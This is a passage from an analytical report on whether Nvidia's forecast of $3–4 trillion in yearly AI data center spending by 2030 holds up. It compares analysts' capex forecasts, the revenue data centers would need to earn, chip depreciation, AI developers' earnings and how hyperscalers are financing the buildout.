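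Two broader forecasts disagree more. Morgan Stanley expected global cloud capex of $1.2 trillion in 2027, up 30%, according to a Chinese report, 金融界's *摩根士丹利预计2027年全球云计算资本支出达1.2万亿美元* (2026). TrendForce expected nine cloud companies to spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027, up 60%. Morgan Stanley's growth rate implies about $920 billion for 2026, close to TrendForce's $957 billion, so the two firms roughly agree about 2026 but disagree about growth in 2027. Morgan Stanley published its forecast in early August, before Kress gave her $1.3 trillion figure and ten weeks before TrendForce's estimate, which may explain some of the gap.

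The next table applies these growth rates to the worldwide estimate of $1.2 trillion. The last column gives the 2030 total if the growth rate halves every year after 2027, so that 60% in 2027 becomes 30% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 7.5% in 2030.

| World growth in 2027 | World total in 2027 | Yearly growth then needed for $3 trillion | For $4 trillion | 2030 total if growth halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
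| 30% (Morgan Stanley's rate) | $1.6 trillion | 24% | 37% | $2.0 trillion |
| 50% (about Goldman Sachs's rate) | $1.8 trillion | 19% | 30% | $2.7 trillion |
| 60% (TrendForce's rate) | $1.9 trillion | 16% | 28% | $3.1 trillion |

How fast spending must grow after 2027 to pass $3 trillion by 2030 depends on how much is spent in 2027. If TrendForce is right about that year, growth can slow sharply afterward. If Morgan Stanley is right, spending has to keep growing by about a quarter every year until 2030. Spending does not reach $4 trillion in any of the three cases if growth halves each year.

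The hyperscalers need to provide only part of this growth. Dell'Oro expects the top four to account for about half of world spending, which would be $1.5–2 trillion in 2030. To reach that from their 2026 guidance, they would need to increase spending by only 20–29% a year. The rest would have to come from neoclouds, AI developers, governments and ordinary companies, most of which have much less cash.

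### What Nvidia's sales suggest

Nvidia's revenue is a second measure of spending. The company reported $115.8 billion for the October quarter, up 103% from a year earlier. If it meets its forecast of $130 billion for the current quarter, its fiscal 2027 revenue will be about $424 billion, nearly double the $216 billion of fiscal 2026.

In August Nvidia forecast growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028, which is roughly calendar 2027. Fortune (2026) calculated that this implied revenue of $690–700 billion, while analysts had expected about $570 billion. Analysts had expected growth of 44%, according to Kyal's *Nvidia postQ* (2026). In November Nvidia raised its outlook to about 75%, citing higher demand and more support from suppliers (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds*, 2026).

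Growth of 75% on $424 billion would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to about $740 billion. About half of the increase in that figure since August comes from the higher growth rate and half from a larger base, because fiscal 2027 is also turning out better than expected. Fiscal 2028 is one week shorter than fiscal 2027, so revenue per week would rise by about 78%.

Nvidia described the August outlook as limited by supply rather than orders. Kress said that meeting customers' own forecasts would have doubled its revenue. On December 1, after Huang's return, she repeated the 75% growth outlook at a UBS conference and said that demand still exceeded supply despite new export controls, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). Nvidia's good forecasting record is for single quarters, not full years.

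If data centers still bring in 93% of Nvidia's sales in fiscal 2028, its data center revenue that year would be about $690 billion. Converting that figure to world data center spending requires an assumption about Nvidia's share. On the estimates above, that share was about 27% in 2025 ($194 billion of $710 billion) and will be about a third in 2026 ($390 billion of $1.2 trillion).

| Nvidia's share of world spending in 2027 | Reason for the assumption | Implied world total |
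|---|---|---|
| 27% | Falls back to its 2025 level | $2.6 trillion |
| 33% | Stays at its 2026 level | $2.1 trillion |
| 40% | Keeps rising at the recent pace | $1.7 trillion |
| 67% | Every data center spends $40 billion of each $60 billion on Nvidia's systems | $1.0 trillion |

A 67% share is unrealistically high because Alphabet and Amazon also use their own chips and data centers still need ordinary servers. A 27% share looks too low because Nvidia now sells more of the equipment in each data center and is raising its prices. A share of about 40% is the most plausible, and it gives a world total in the middle of the $1.6–1.9 trillion range implied by the analysts' growth rates.

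TrendForce's forecast for AI servers is also compatible with Nvidia's outlook. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reported that TrendForce expects AI server revenue of nearly $920 billion in 2027, partly because higher component costs are raising the price of a rack. Computing equipment made up about 80% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the spring. At that share, it would bring in about $550 billion of the $690 billion, or about 60% of TrendForce's total. The rest could go to makers of rival chips and to the companies that build the servers. But the two forecasts are not independent, so their agreement only modestly supports either one.

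If Nvidia kept a 40% share of data center spending until 2030, the forecast would imply data center revenue of $1.2–1.6 trillion that year. Its sales would have to grow by 20–32% a year after fiscal 2028, much more slowly than they are growing now. Nvidia seems to be planning for growth beyond 2027. Kerravala reports that its supply agreements extend through the end of the decade, and Kress said in August that AWS would deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. But she also said that the largest parts of the supply commitments fall in the first three years, so the commitments are good evidence for 2027 and 2028 but much weaker evidence for 2030.

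### How other forecasts compare

Forecasts for the AI buildout are often hard to compare because some cover one year and others several. In *The cost of compute* (2025), the consultancy McKinsey estimated that the world would need to spend a cumulative $6.7 trillion on data centers by 2030, whereas Nvidia's forecast is $3–4 trillion a year by then. AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs, forecast in November 2025 that the data center market would reach about $1 trillion a year by 2030, counting the chips and systems that companies like AMD sell but not buildings or power equipment.

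| Forecaster | Date | Scope | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | May 2026 | AI infrastructure | Annual, end of the decade | $3–4 trillion |
| Dell'Oro Group | August 2026 | All data centers, world | Annual, 2030 | Over $3 trillion |
| Dell'Oro Group | Early 2026 | All data centers, world | Annual, 2030 | $1.7 trillion |
| AMD | November 2025 | Data center chips and systems, world | Annual, 2030 | About $1 trillion |
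| McKinsey | April 2025 | All data centers, world | Cumulative, 2025–2030 | $6.7 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley | July 2025 | Data centers, world | Cumulative, 2025–2028 | $2.9 trillion |
| TrendForce | October 2026 | Nine American and Chinese cloud companies | Annual, 2027 | Over $1.5 trillion |
| Kress, for Nvidia | August 2026 | Top five hyperscalers | Annual, 2027 | $1.3 trillion |
| S&P Global Ratings | August 2026 | Six American companies | Annual, 2027 | Over $1.3 trillion |
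| Goldman Sachs | September 2026 | Five American hyperscalers | Annual, 2027 | $1.2 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley | August 2026 | Global cloud companies | Annual, 2027 | $1.2 trillion |
| Fitzgerald | October 2026 | Four hyperscalers | Annual, 2027 | About $1 trillion |

The older forecasts for 2030 all imply total spending of about $1.4–1.7 trillion that year. If spending started at $710 billion in 2025 and grew at a constant rate to total $6.7 trillion over the six years through 2030, it would grow 18% a year and reach $1.6 trillion in 2030. AMD's forecast of $1 trillion covers only equipment. In August 2025 Huang put Nvidia's equipment at roughly 60–70% of a data center's cost, so AMD's figure corresponds to total spending of about $1.4–1.7 trillion. In early 2026 Dell'Oro forecast $1.7 trillion, as Fibre Systems reported.

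When Kress first described the $3–4 trillion as annual spending, in November 2025, the figure was about twice what others expected, and different definitions do not explain the gap. If spending grew steadily from 2025 to reach $3–4 trillion in 2030, it would total $10–12 trillion over the six years, compared with McKinsey's $6.7 trillion.

Dell'Oro has since closed most of the gap with Huang's forecast. Dell'Oro Group's *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030* (2026) reported that the firm's forecast for 2030 had nearly doubled since January. Fung attributed the increase to larger hyperscaler budgets, higher projections for data center power capacity, and more expensive components. He expects spending to grow fastest among AI developers and neoclouds, at nearly 60% a year, and uncertain returns to hold back ordinary companies.

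Dell'Oro's $3.2 trillion forecast is the best outside support for Nvidia's, but it supports only the bottom of Nvidia's range. Dell'Oro also counts ordinary servers and storage, which Nvidia's "AI infrastructure" may leave out. If ordinary equipment made up a fifth of the $3.2 trillion, AI infrastructure would come to about $2.6 trillion, short of $3 trillion. No other outside forecast in the table comes near $4 trillion for a single year.

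### A year of upward revisions

Forecasters have raised nearly every forecast they have updated. According to Kress's comments on successive calls, analysts' estimate of what the largest cloud companies would spend in 2026 rose from less than $400 billion at the start of 2025 to nearly $800 billion by August 2026. Morgan Stanley raised its 2027 forecast by $170 billion after one round of quarterly results, and TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 growth from 50% to 60%.

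Dell'Oro's forecasts were too low even for the near future. Lightwave's *Hyperscaler AI deployments accelerate Q2 data center capex by 43%* reported in September 2025 that the firm expected worldwide growth of more than 30% that year and slower growth in 2026. Although most of 2025 was over when Dell'Oro made that forecast, growth for the year was 57%, and it is likely to be even faster in 2026. Morgan Stanley's forecast of $2.9 trillion in total spending for 2025–2028 also looks too low. At current estimates, cumulative spending will pass that amount during 2027, more than a year early.

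Nvidia has not changed its range since August 2025, while other forecasters have moved toward it. Nvidia's executives deserve some credit for expecting this growth when most analysts did not, but their forecast for 2030 could still be wrong. Forecasters who keep raising their numbers to match the latest budgets will also be late to notice a downturn. In March, Dell'Oro forecast more than 50% growth for 2026 but also warned that spending at this level could lead to overcapacity. Its doubled forecast for 2030 depends partly on the hyperscalers' current budgets and would probably fall if they cut them.

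## Whether AI can earn enough to pay for it

Hyperscalers can keep raising their budgets only if the data centers they have already built earn enough, and Nvidia and its doubters disagree mainly about whether they will. Huang's formula, "compute equals revenues", implies that owners will be able to sell whatever computing capacity they build. The doubters think customers outside the AI industry will not pay trillions of dollars a year before the machines become obsolete.

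### What one year's data centers must earn

Suppose the world spends $3.5 trillion on data centers in one year, the middle of Nvidia's range, and divides it as Alphabet does. About $2.28 trillion (65%) goes to servers and networking that last six years, and $1.23 trillion (35%) goes to buildings and power equipment that last, say, 20 years. Yearly depreciation is then $379 billion on the servers and networking and $61 billion on the buildings and power equipment, or about $440 billion in total.

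Running costs are smaller. At $60 billion per gigawatt, $3.5 trillion buys about 58 gigawatts of capacity. Running it around the clock takes about 510 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which costs roughly $40 billion at $80 per megawatt-hour. The table also includes a rough allowance of $60 billion for staff, repairs, insurance and property tax.

Investors also expect a return. The research firm Gartner uses 12% a year as the minimum for this kind of investment, according to *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026). Owners would need to make equal payments of about $717 billion a year to repay the equipment over six years and the buildings over 20, with 12% a year on the unpaid balance, which is $277 billion a year more than depreciation.

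| Yearly cost of $3.5 trillion of data centers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Depreciation of equipment | $379 billion |
| Depreciation of buildings | $61 billion |
| 12% return | $277 billion |
| Electricity | $40 billion |
| Staff, repairs, insurance and tax | $60 billion |
| Total | About $820 billion |

Owners therefore need about 23 cents of revenue a year for every dollar they spend. With an 8% return the total falls to about $720 billion, and with no return it is $540 billion.

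This is only the revenue from computing. An AI developer that rents the machines also has to pay its researchers and sales staff, so its customers have to pay more than the data center's owner receives.

### How the years add up

The next year's spending adds new costs while revenue still has to cover the cost of the earlier machines. The table below assumes that world spending grows steadily from about $1.2 trillion in 2026 to $3.5 trillion in 2030, and that each year's data centers start bringing in revenue the following year. It leaves out everything built before 2025.

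| Year | Spending in that year | Revenue needed from data centers built since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.2 trillion | $0.2 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.6 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.0 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| 2029 | $2.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 2030 | $3.5 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| 2031 | n/a | $2.7 trillion |

If spending then stayed at $3.5 trillion a year, the revenue needed would still rise above $5 trillion by 2036, as bigger purchases replaced the smaller ones of the 2020s. Because the revenue needed lags spending, a boom looks more affordable at the start than it will later. In 2028 the owners would need only $0.8 trillion of revenue to justify what they had already built, while committing themselves to far more.

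Some of the revenue needed to cover this spending already exists. The totals cover all data centers, including those that run ordinary cloud services, search and advertising. Part of the spending also replaces older machines, and their users will keep paying.

### Why published estimates differ so much

The consultancy Bain & Company estimates that the AI industry will need about $6 trillion in annual revenue by 2031 (Dina, 2026, *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*). Bain expects spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion a year and assumes that capital spending equals about 25% of the industry's revenue, in line with trends among cloud providers. At the same ratio, Nvidia's forecast of $3–4 trillion a year would require $12–16 trillion in annual revenue, or 8–11% of the world's expected output in 2030.

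That rule is too strict for an industry that is still growing fast. AWS's capex in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded its revenue for the quarter because it was building for future customers. The rule makes more sense in the long run, because AI companies have many costs besides computing and would have little left to cover them if their revenue never grew to several times their capex.

Bain expects existing kinds of AI products to bring in at most $1.8 trillion of the $6 trillion, with $1–1.4 trillion coming from businesses and the rest from consumers. Toward the other $4.2 trillion, it estimates that chatbots with advertisements could add about $200 billion, self-driving vehicles and other industrial automation $400 billion, and robots and simulations $900 billion. The remaining $2.7 trillion or so would have to come from products whose revenue Bain has not estimated, some of which do not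 exist yet.

A year earlier, Bain & Company estimated in *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) that the industry would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short. It assumed data center investment of $500 billion a year, according to DataCenterNews' *AI demands could drive USD $500 billion annual data centre spend* (2025). Bain has since tripled its estimates of both spending and required revenue, and the shortfall has grown fivefold because its estimate of how much AI can earn has risen much less.

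Gartner expects capital spending on AI to total $7.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030. It calculates that data center owners need a total of $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to justify that spending, but expects them to receive no more than $3.6 trillion. It warns that they may have to write down over $3.5 trillion of their investment.

Since $8.5 trillion is more than the whole investment, Gartner appears to want owners to recover nearly all their money by 2030, even though machines bought that year could earn until 2036. If owners instead needed to earn 23 cents a year per dollar spent, Gartner's spending forecast would require roughly $3.3–4.2 trillion by 2030, depending on how soon new machines start to earn. That is close to the $3.6 trillion Gartner expects, so most of the gap between $3.6 trillion and $8.5 trillion seems to come from the 2030 deadline.

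This supports Nvidia's forecast less than it may seem to, because Nvidia expects much more spending than Gartner does. Gartner expects AI software, services and consumer products to bring in $4.4 trillion by 2030, apparently in that year alone, with at most 30% going toward the infrastructure. That would give the infrastructure's owners at most about $1.3 trillion. On Nvidia's path they would need $1.9 trillion, or about 43% of what customers pay. This is possible, since AI developers currently spend very heavily on computing, but developers hope to keep more of the money as they mature.

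American AI capacity alone would need to earn $3.55 trillion a year once the data centers built by 2032 are mature, according to a Columbia Business School model described in EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026). The model assumes investment of nearly $9 trillion, so the revenue needed is 39 cents a year per dollar invested, well above the 23 cents calculated here. A shorter equipment life could account for much of the difference.

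| Estimate | Spending assumed | Revenue required |
|---|---|---|
| Bain, September 2025 | $500 billion a year by 2030 | $2 trillion a year by 2030 |
| Bain, September 2026 | $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 | About $6 trillion a year by 2031 |
| Gartner, October 2026 | $7.5 trillion in total, 2025–2030 | $8.5 trillion in total through 2030 |
| Columbia, October 2026 | Nearly $9 trillion in total, US only, 2025–2032 | $3.55 trillion a year at maturity |
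| Calculation above | $11.7 trillion in total, 2025–2030 | $2.7 trillion a year in 2031, for computing only |

### How long AI chips stay useful

Much depends on the assumption that equipment lasts six years. The next table repeats the $3.5 trillion example with other lifetimes.

| Life of equipment | Yearly depreciation, including buildings | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $820 billion | $1.2 trillion |
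| 4 years | $630 billion | $1.0 trillion |
| 6 years | $440 billion | $0.8 trillion |
| 8 years | $350 billion | $0.7 trillion |

Burry, the investor who compared Nvidia with Cisco, argues that the hyperscalers overstate their profits by overestimating how long their chips will last. He estimated in late 2025 that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) points out that companies that used to depreciate servers over three or four years now take five or six, which has materially raised their reported profits.

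The companies have revised equipment lifespans in different directions. In early 2025, Amazon cut the useful life of some equipment from six years to five because AI technology was developing faster. It also took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it had decided to retire early. In the same few weeks, Meta extended the useful life of most of its servers to five and a half years. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) reports that Microsoft lengthened its data center lifespans in July 2026.

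Burry called the practice a common fraud, but Cooper is not persuaded that the estimates are unreasonable. Two companies can plan to use the same machine for different lengths of time, and one that overestimates will have to report the loss later. Cooper is more concerned about American accounting rules, which do not require companies to depreciate an asset's short-lived parts separately from its long-lived ones. Depreciation in the first years may therefore be too low even if companies make their estimates honestly.

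GPUs rarely wear out. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that the operators of one research cluster replaced six of more than 1,000 cards, a rate of less than 1% a year. Google withdrew its last P100 chips from its cloud nine years after the model's launch, and Microsoft withdrew its V100s after eight. These retirement ages somewhat overstate the life of a typical card, because cloud companies kept buying both chips after launch.

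Nvidia has replied to critics that even its six-year-old chips are still fully rented. Nadella similarly argued in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia, responds in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) that a working chip does not prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough. A company can spread the cost of a chip over the right number of years and still earn too little from it.

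Rental prices are better evidence because they measure what an old chip earns. The H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026 and was advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the lower price, a chip rented out 80% of the time brings in about $19,000 a year. If the owner paid $50,000 for the chip and its share of the server, network and building, that is 38 cents a year per dollar spent, well above the 23 cents needed. The owner would miss a 12% return only if the rent fell below about $1.70 an hour.

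So the three-year life that critics assume looks too short for chips from 2022. But today's rents come from a shortage, and newer machines are far better. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that Nvidia's B300 rented for $10.85 an hour in late November. That is about four times the H100's rent in October, although the two prices come from different measures. If B300s were plentiful and Nvidia's claimed 35-fold cut in cost per token held for ordinary work, hardly anyone would pay $2.74 an hour for an H100.

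Chips therefore probably stay in use for six years, but they earn most of their money early, as Zeoli also argues. Spreading the cost evenly over those years hides this. An owner who buys during a shortage can recover much of the price before rents fall, but one who buys just before supply catches up may never recover it.

### What AI companies earn now

AI revenue has grown fast. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than five times as much as a year earlier.

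| Company or division | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion | Almost threefold |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | About twelvefold |
| AWS | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Google Cloud | About $31 billion | 103% |
| Microsoft Azure | n/a | 48% |

The Google Cloud figure comes from applying the 103% growth rate to its revenue of $15.2 billion a year earlier. Microsoft does not give a quarterly figure for Azure, but PYMNTS reported in July that Azure's revenue had passed $100 billion for the first time.

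OpenAI is losing far more than Anthropic. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, down from $2.50 the quarter before. Anthropic lost $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the previous quarter. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, the company attributed the loss mainly to computing it had bought at short notice, which costs much more than computing under its multi-year contracts. Without stock-based pay and charges for a donation program, Anthropic would have made a profit of 15% of revenue.

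Kress told investors in February that "tokens are profitable". That can be true even if a developer loses money overall, because it may earn more from each answer than the answer costs, then spend more than that profit on training its next model. For data center owners, the source of the developer's money matters more than whether it is spent on answers or training. A company that spends twice its revenue is relying on its investors.

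Annualized revenue, or the run rate, is more recent than quarterly revenue but less reliable. Anthropic put its run rate at about $81 billion at the end of October, up from roughly $71 billion a month earlier. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that the company multiplies four weeks of usage fees by 13 and a month of subscriptions by 12, so one busy month raises the figure for the whole year. Actual revenue in the third quarter works out to $68 billion a year. Anthropic also warned investors that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

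OpenAI's growth may already have stalled. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A data center planned on those projections would now have fewer customers than its owner expected, though two months is a short time and OpenAI had grown by almost 50% in the quarter before.

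Amazon is more optimistic. It forecasts more than 40% growth for AWS in both 2027 and 2028 and believes AWS can become a trillion-dollar business in five to ten years, according to Fitzgerald. Two years of 40% growth would raise AWS's revenue from the current pace of $184 billion a year to about $360 billion.

If Amazon is right, its spending makes sense. AWS's capex in the third quarter was equivalent to about $204 billion a year, which would require about $48 billion of additional yearly revenue at 23 cents per dollar spent. Growth of 40% from the current pace would add $74 billion. This comparison makes AWS's position look slightly better than it is, because some of the new machines replace old ones and some of the new revenue pays for software and staff. It is still the best evidence that a large cloud company can build at this speed and earn an adequate return.

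### Counting each dollar once

Adding the revenue of AI developers to that of cloud companies would make the industry look larger than it is. If a bank pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays AWS $60 of it for computing, the two companies report $160 of revenue, but the bank has spent only $100. A forecaster can avoid this by counting only what final customers pay or only what data center owners receive.

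Even the developers' revenue figures are not quite comparable. Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is smaller than it looks.

Cloud revenue also includes money from investors. OpenAI's customers covered less than half of its costs in the third quarter, and investors funded the rest, including some of its computing. Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so part of what they invest returns to them as revenue. Ehsan notes that this makes it hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment.

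The two leading developers had a combined annual revenue run rate of about $131 billion by late 2026, measured by what customers pay. Microsoft's Copilot assistant had 30 million paid seats in July, which would bring in up to $11 billion a year more at the original price of $30 a month, though large customers usually get discounts. Google and many smaller companies also sell AI directly. According to the earlier table, data centers built in 2025 and 2026 will need about $450 billion of revenue in 2027. Sales of AI models cannot cover that yet, so the hyperscalers are paying much of the cost with revenue from their older businesses.

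### Whether customers gain enough to keep paying

Customers are paying more, which is the simplest evidence that they find AI useful. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from the tokens customers use, and a smaller part from subscriptions. But customers who pay by the token can cut their spending at once if the results disappoint.

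Customers' gains are harder to measure. Nadella said in July that a trial of Copilot in England's National Health Service saved employees an average of 43 minutes a day, and that the service was giving it to 505,000 people. If an employee costs $50,000 a year and works seven and a half hours a day, saving 43 minutes a day is worth nearly $4,800 a year, about 13 times Copilot's original price of $360 a year.

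The time AI saves is not always worth what the employee is paid for it. Britain's Department for Business and Trade evaluated Copilot in its own offices in late 2024 and found no good evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Hong also links to an August 2026 Fortune article on OpenAI research that found no correlation between AI use and revenue per employee. The benefits could still be large, since a company can use AI to cut costs without selling more, and AI agents capable of long tasks are new. But the time savings that vendors report are a poor guide to how much customers will eventually pay.

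Even if customers gain a great deal from AI, AI companies may keep only a small part of it. *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M* (Ivezic, 2026) estimates that AI companies need $2.5 trillion a year in revenue to justify current spending, which could mean replacing 25 million to 250 million workers. If each job is worth $100,000 a year, replacing 25 million workers would be enough only if AI companies kept all the savings. If they kept a tenth, they would have to replace 250 million, which is more workers than the United States has.

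In the Copilot example, Microsoft would receive about 7.5% of the value of the time saved. Customers have good reason to keep paying at that price, but data center owners would need them to use far more AI. Competition may keep AI companies' share of the value low. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the quarter before, and OpenAI has also cut its prices aggressively. So far, greater use has more than made up for the lower prices.

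The doubters' best argument is probably that competition will pass most of AI's value on to customers, as happened with the fiber networks of the 1990s, even if AI is worth trillions of dollars to the world. Nvidia's supporters would answer that AI can also do work that nobody was paying for before, so the wages it saves are a poor measure of what it can earn.

### Advertising and other indirect earnings

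Companies can also earn a return on AI without selling it. If a better model increases Meta's advertising revenue, the extra profit counts as a return on the data center, just as profit from subscriptions would. This matters to Nvidia's forecast because Kress expects existing hyperscale work to provide about half of the long-term opportunity.

Meta's gains in ad clicks and conversions support this argument, but the latest results from other companies are weaker. Google Search revenue rose 12% in the third quarter of 2026, to $63.4 billion, after growing 17% and 19% in the previous two quarters, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Analysts had expected 15%. Amazon's advertising revenue also rose 12%, less than analysts had hoped. Investors fear that chatbots are taking users away from search. If so, Google is spending heavily on AI partly to protect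 income it already had.

Google Search's 12% growth is worth about $27 billion a year, and some of it would have happened without AI. Search growth alone could not justify Alphabet's capital spending, which is running at more than $200 billion a year, but much of that spending serves the fast-growing cloud business.

Advertising also has an upper limit. The world spends a little over $1 trillion a year on advertising of all kinds. Better targeting can increase that total, but companies have to pay for advertisements out of their own sales. If existing hyperscale work had to provide half of the $2.7 trillion needed in 2031, or about $1.35 trillion, much of that half would have to come from ordinary cloud services.

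Meta also has the problem that its newer AI products do not earn much yet. It told investors in October that its Muse AI takes a lot of computing to run. It expects to make Muse more than ten times as efficient within a year, and says this will make it profitable "once the revenue lines are at scale". If Meta succeeds, it will cover its costs partly by using less computing per user, which helps Nvidia only if use grows more than tenfold.

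### What to look for by 2028

On the path to $3.5 trillion a year, data centers built from 2025 through 2027 need about $800 billion of revenue in 2028. If existing businesses provide half, as Kress's estimate suggests, new AI products have to bring in the other $400 billion. If AI companies spend 60% of their revenue on computing, their customers would have to pay them nearly $700 billion in 2028. At Gartner's figure of 30%, customers would have to pay over $1.3 trillion.

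AI sales of about $700 billion in 2028, with no sale counted twice and growth still around 50% a year, would therefore be good support for the forecast. That is roughly five times the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026, although other companies' sales count too. Both developers' revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter. At that rate it would grow fivefold in a year, and at half that rate it would reach that level around the middle of 2028.

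Sales below $350 billion would cover only half of what the owners need, and would weaken the case for Huang's forecast unless advertising or ordinary cloud services did far better than they are now. Even with higher sales, slow growth would be a bad sign, because the revenue needed on this path more than triples between 2028 and 2031. A deliberate slowdown in AI development could also lower demand, and Fitzgerald's forecast of $1 trillion in hyperscaler capex for 2027 assumes no serious "pacing".

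Investors can check the cloud companies' progress every quarter. If AWS grows by over 40% in both years, Amazon, at least, will have little reason to cut back. The developers' losses matter as much as their sales, because $700 billion of revenue would be weak support if they were still spending twice that. By then, the developers would need to pay for most of their computing with revenue from customers, and OpenAI is a long way from doing so.

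## Whether the spending can be financed

The hyperscalers used to pay for their data centers with cash from their older businesses and had plenty left over. By the autumn of 2026 most of that surplus was gone. The four largest buyers' combined free cash flow over the twelve months to September was about $62 billion, according to Fitzgerald, down from $209 billion a year earlier. The twelve-month figure was still $151 billion at the end of June, so more than half of the fall came in the last quarter, and another drop of that size would make the figure negative.

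Microsoft was the only one of the four with positive free cash flow in the third quarter. Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion while it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, leaving it about $35 billion short, according to Moltzen's *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (2026). Alphabet was $9.1 billion short, partly because it paid a European Commission fine and bought inventory for the TPU systems it sells. Its free cash flow had turned negative in the second quarter for the first time since it went public in 2004, and its shares fell more than 7% on the news, Fortune (2026) reported.

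Few people expected this to happen so soon. The research group Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of these four companies and Oracle up to early 2026. It found that operating cash flow, the cash a company's business generates before any investment, was growing by about 23% a year and cash capex by about 70%. On those trends, Alphabet's capex would have overtaken its operating cash flow around the start of 2027, and Meta's in the third quarter of 2027. Both companies' capex exceeded their operating cash flow in 2026, at least for a quarter.

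All five companies are still profitable, but they can no longer pay for everything themselves, so they need lenders and investors to agree with their plans. Amazon told investors in October, "We can fund this plan."

### The gap in 2030

Huang is confident that his customers' cash flow will keep growing. Fitzgerald's figures can be used to estimate how much growth his forecast would require. The four companies' capex in the twelve months to September was about $640 billion, assuming they spent $125 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Adding the $62 billion of free cash flow gives operating cash flow of about $700 billion. That is slightly high for those twelve months, because Fitzgerald counts finance leases that require little cash at signing, but it should be about right for calendar 2026.

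If the four provide half of the world's data center spending in 2030, their share of Nvidia's forecast is $1.5–2 trillion.

| Yearly growth in operating cash flow | Operating cash flow in 2030 | If the four spend $1.5 trillion | If the four spend $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $1.2 trillion | $0.3 trillion short | $0.8 trillion short |
| 23% (recent trend) | $1.6 trillion | $0.1 trillion left over | $0.4 trillion short |
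| 30% | $2.0 trillion | $0.5 trillion left over | About even |

The companies also have to finance their spending in the years before 2030. Suppose their cash flow grows by 23% a year, they spend $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, and their spending then rises at a steady rate. They would need about $0.2 trillion of outside money in total if annual spending reached $1.5 trillion in 2030, and about $1 trillion if it reached $2 trillion. The actual amounts would be higher, because the same cash has to pay for dividends, share buybacks and Amazon's warehouses.

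Matt Brill, who manages investment-grade bonds at the fund company Invesco, expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to bottom out at about −$200 billion in 2027 and to be positive again by 2029 (*Who pays for the AI revolution?*, 2026). But his forecast is partly based on the assumption that capex growth slows, which fits the bottom of Nvidia's range much better than the top. On the path to $2 trillion, the shortfall would widen every year.

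Brill also notes that hyperscaler debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while yearly EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) has risen by $323 billion. Most companies could easily carry new debt only slightly larger than the increase in their yearly earnings. But EBITDA makes these companies' finances look stronger than they are, because it excludes depreciation, the cost that rises most when a company buys servers. Brill's funds may hold the companies' bonds, so he too may have an interest in the outcome.

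The other half of the forecast, also $1.5–2 trillion a year, is harder to finance because few of the remaining buyers have a large profitable business to draw on. If they raised two-thirds of it from lenders and investors, that would come to $1.0–1.3 trillion a year. For comparison, all American companies together issued $1.9 trillion of bonds in the first eight months of 2026, a pace of nearly $2.9 trillion a year.

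### Where the outside money comes from

Corporate bonds are the simplest source of financing. A company borrows from many investors at once, promises fixed interest and can spend the money on anything. Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet borrowed $50 billion and €15 billion this way from October 29 to November 5, 2026. (Moltzen cites Microsoft's bond filing, though Brill wrote at the end of November that the company had issued no debt that year.) Amazon had issued the most over the year, $63 billion plus about $36 billion in foreign currencies. *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July the companies were also crowding into European bond markets.

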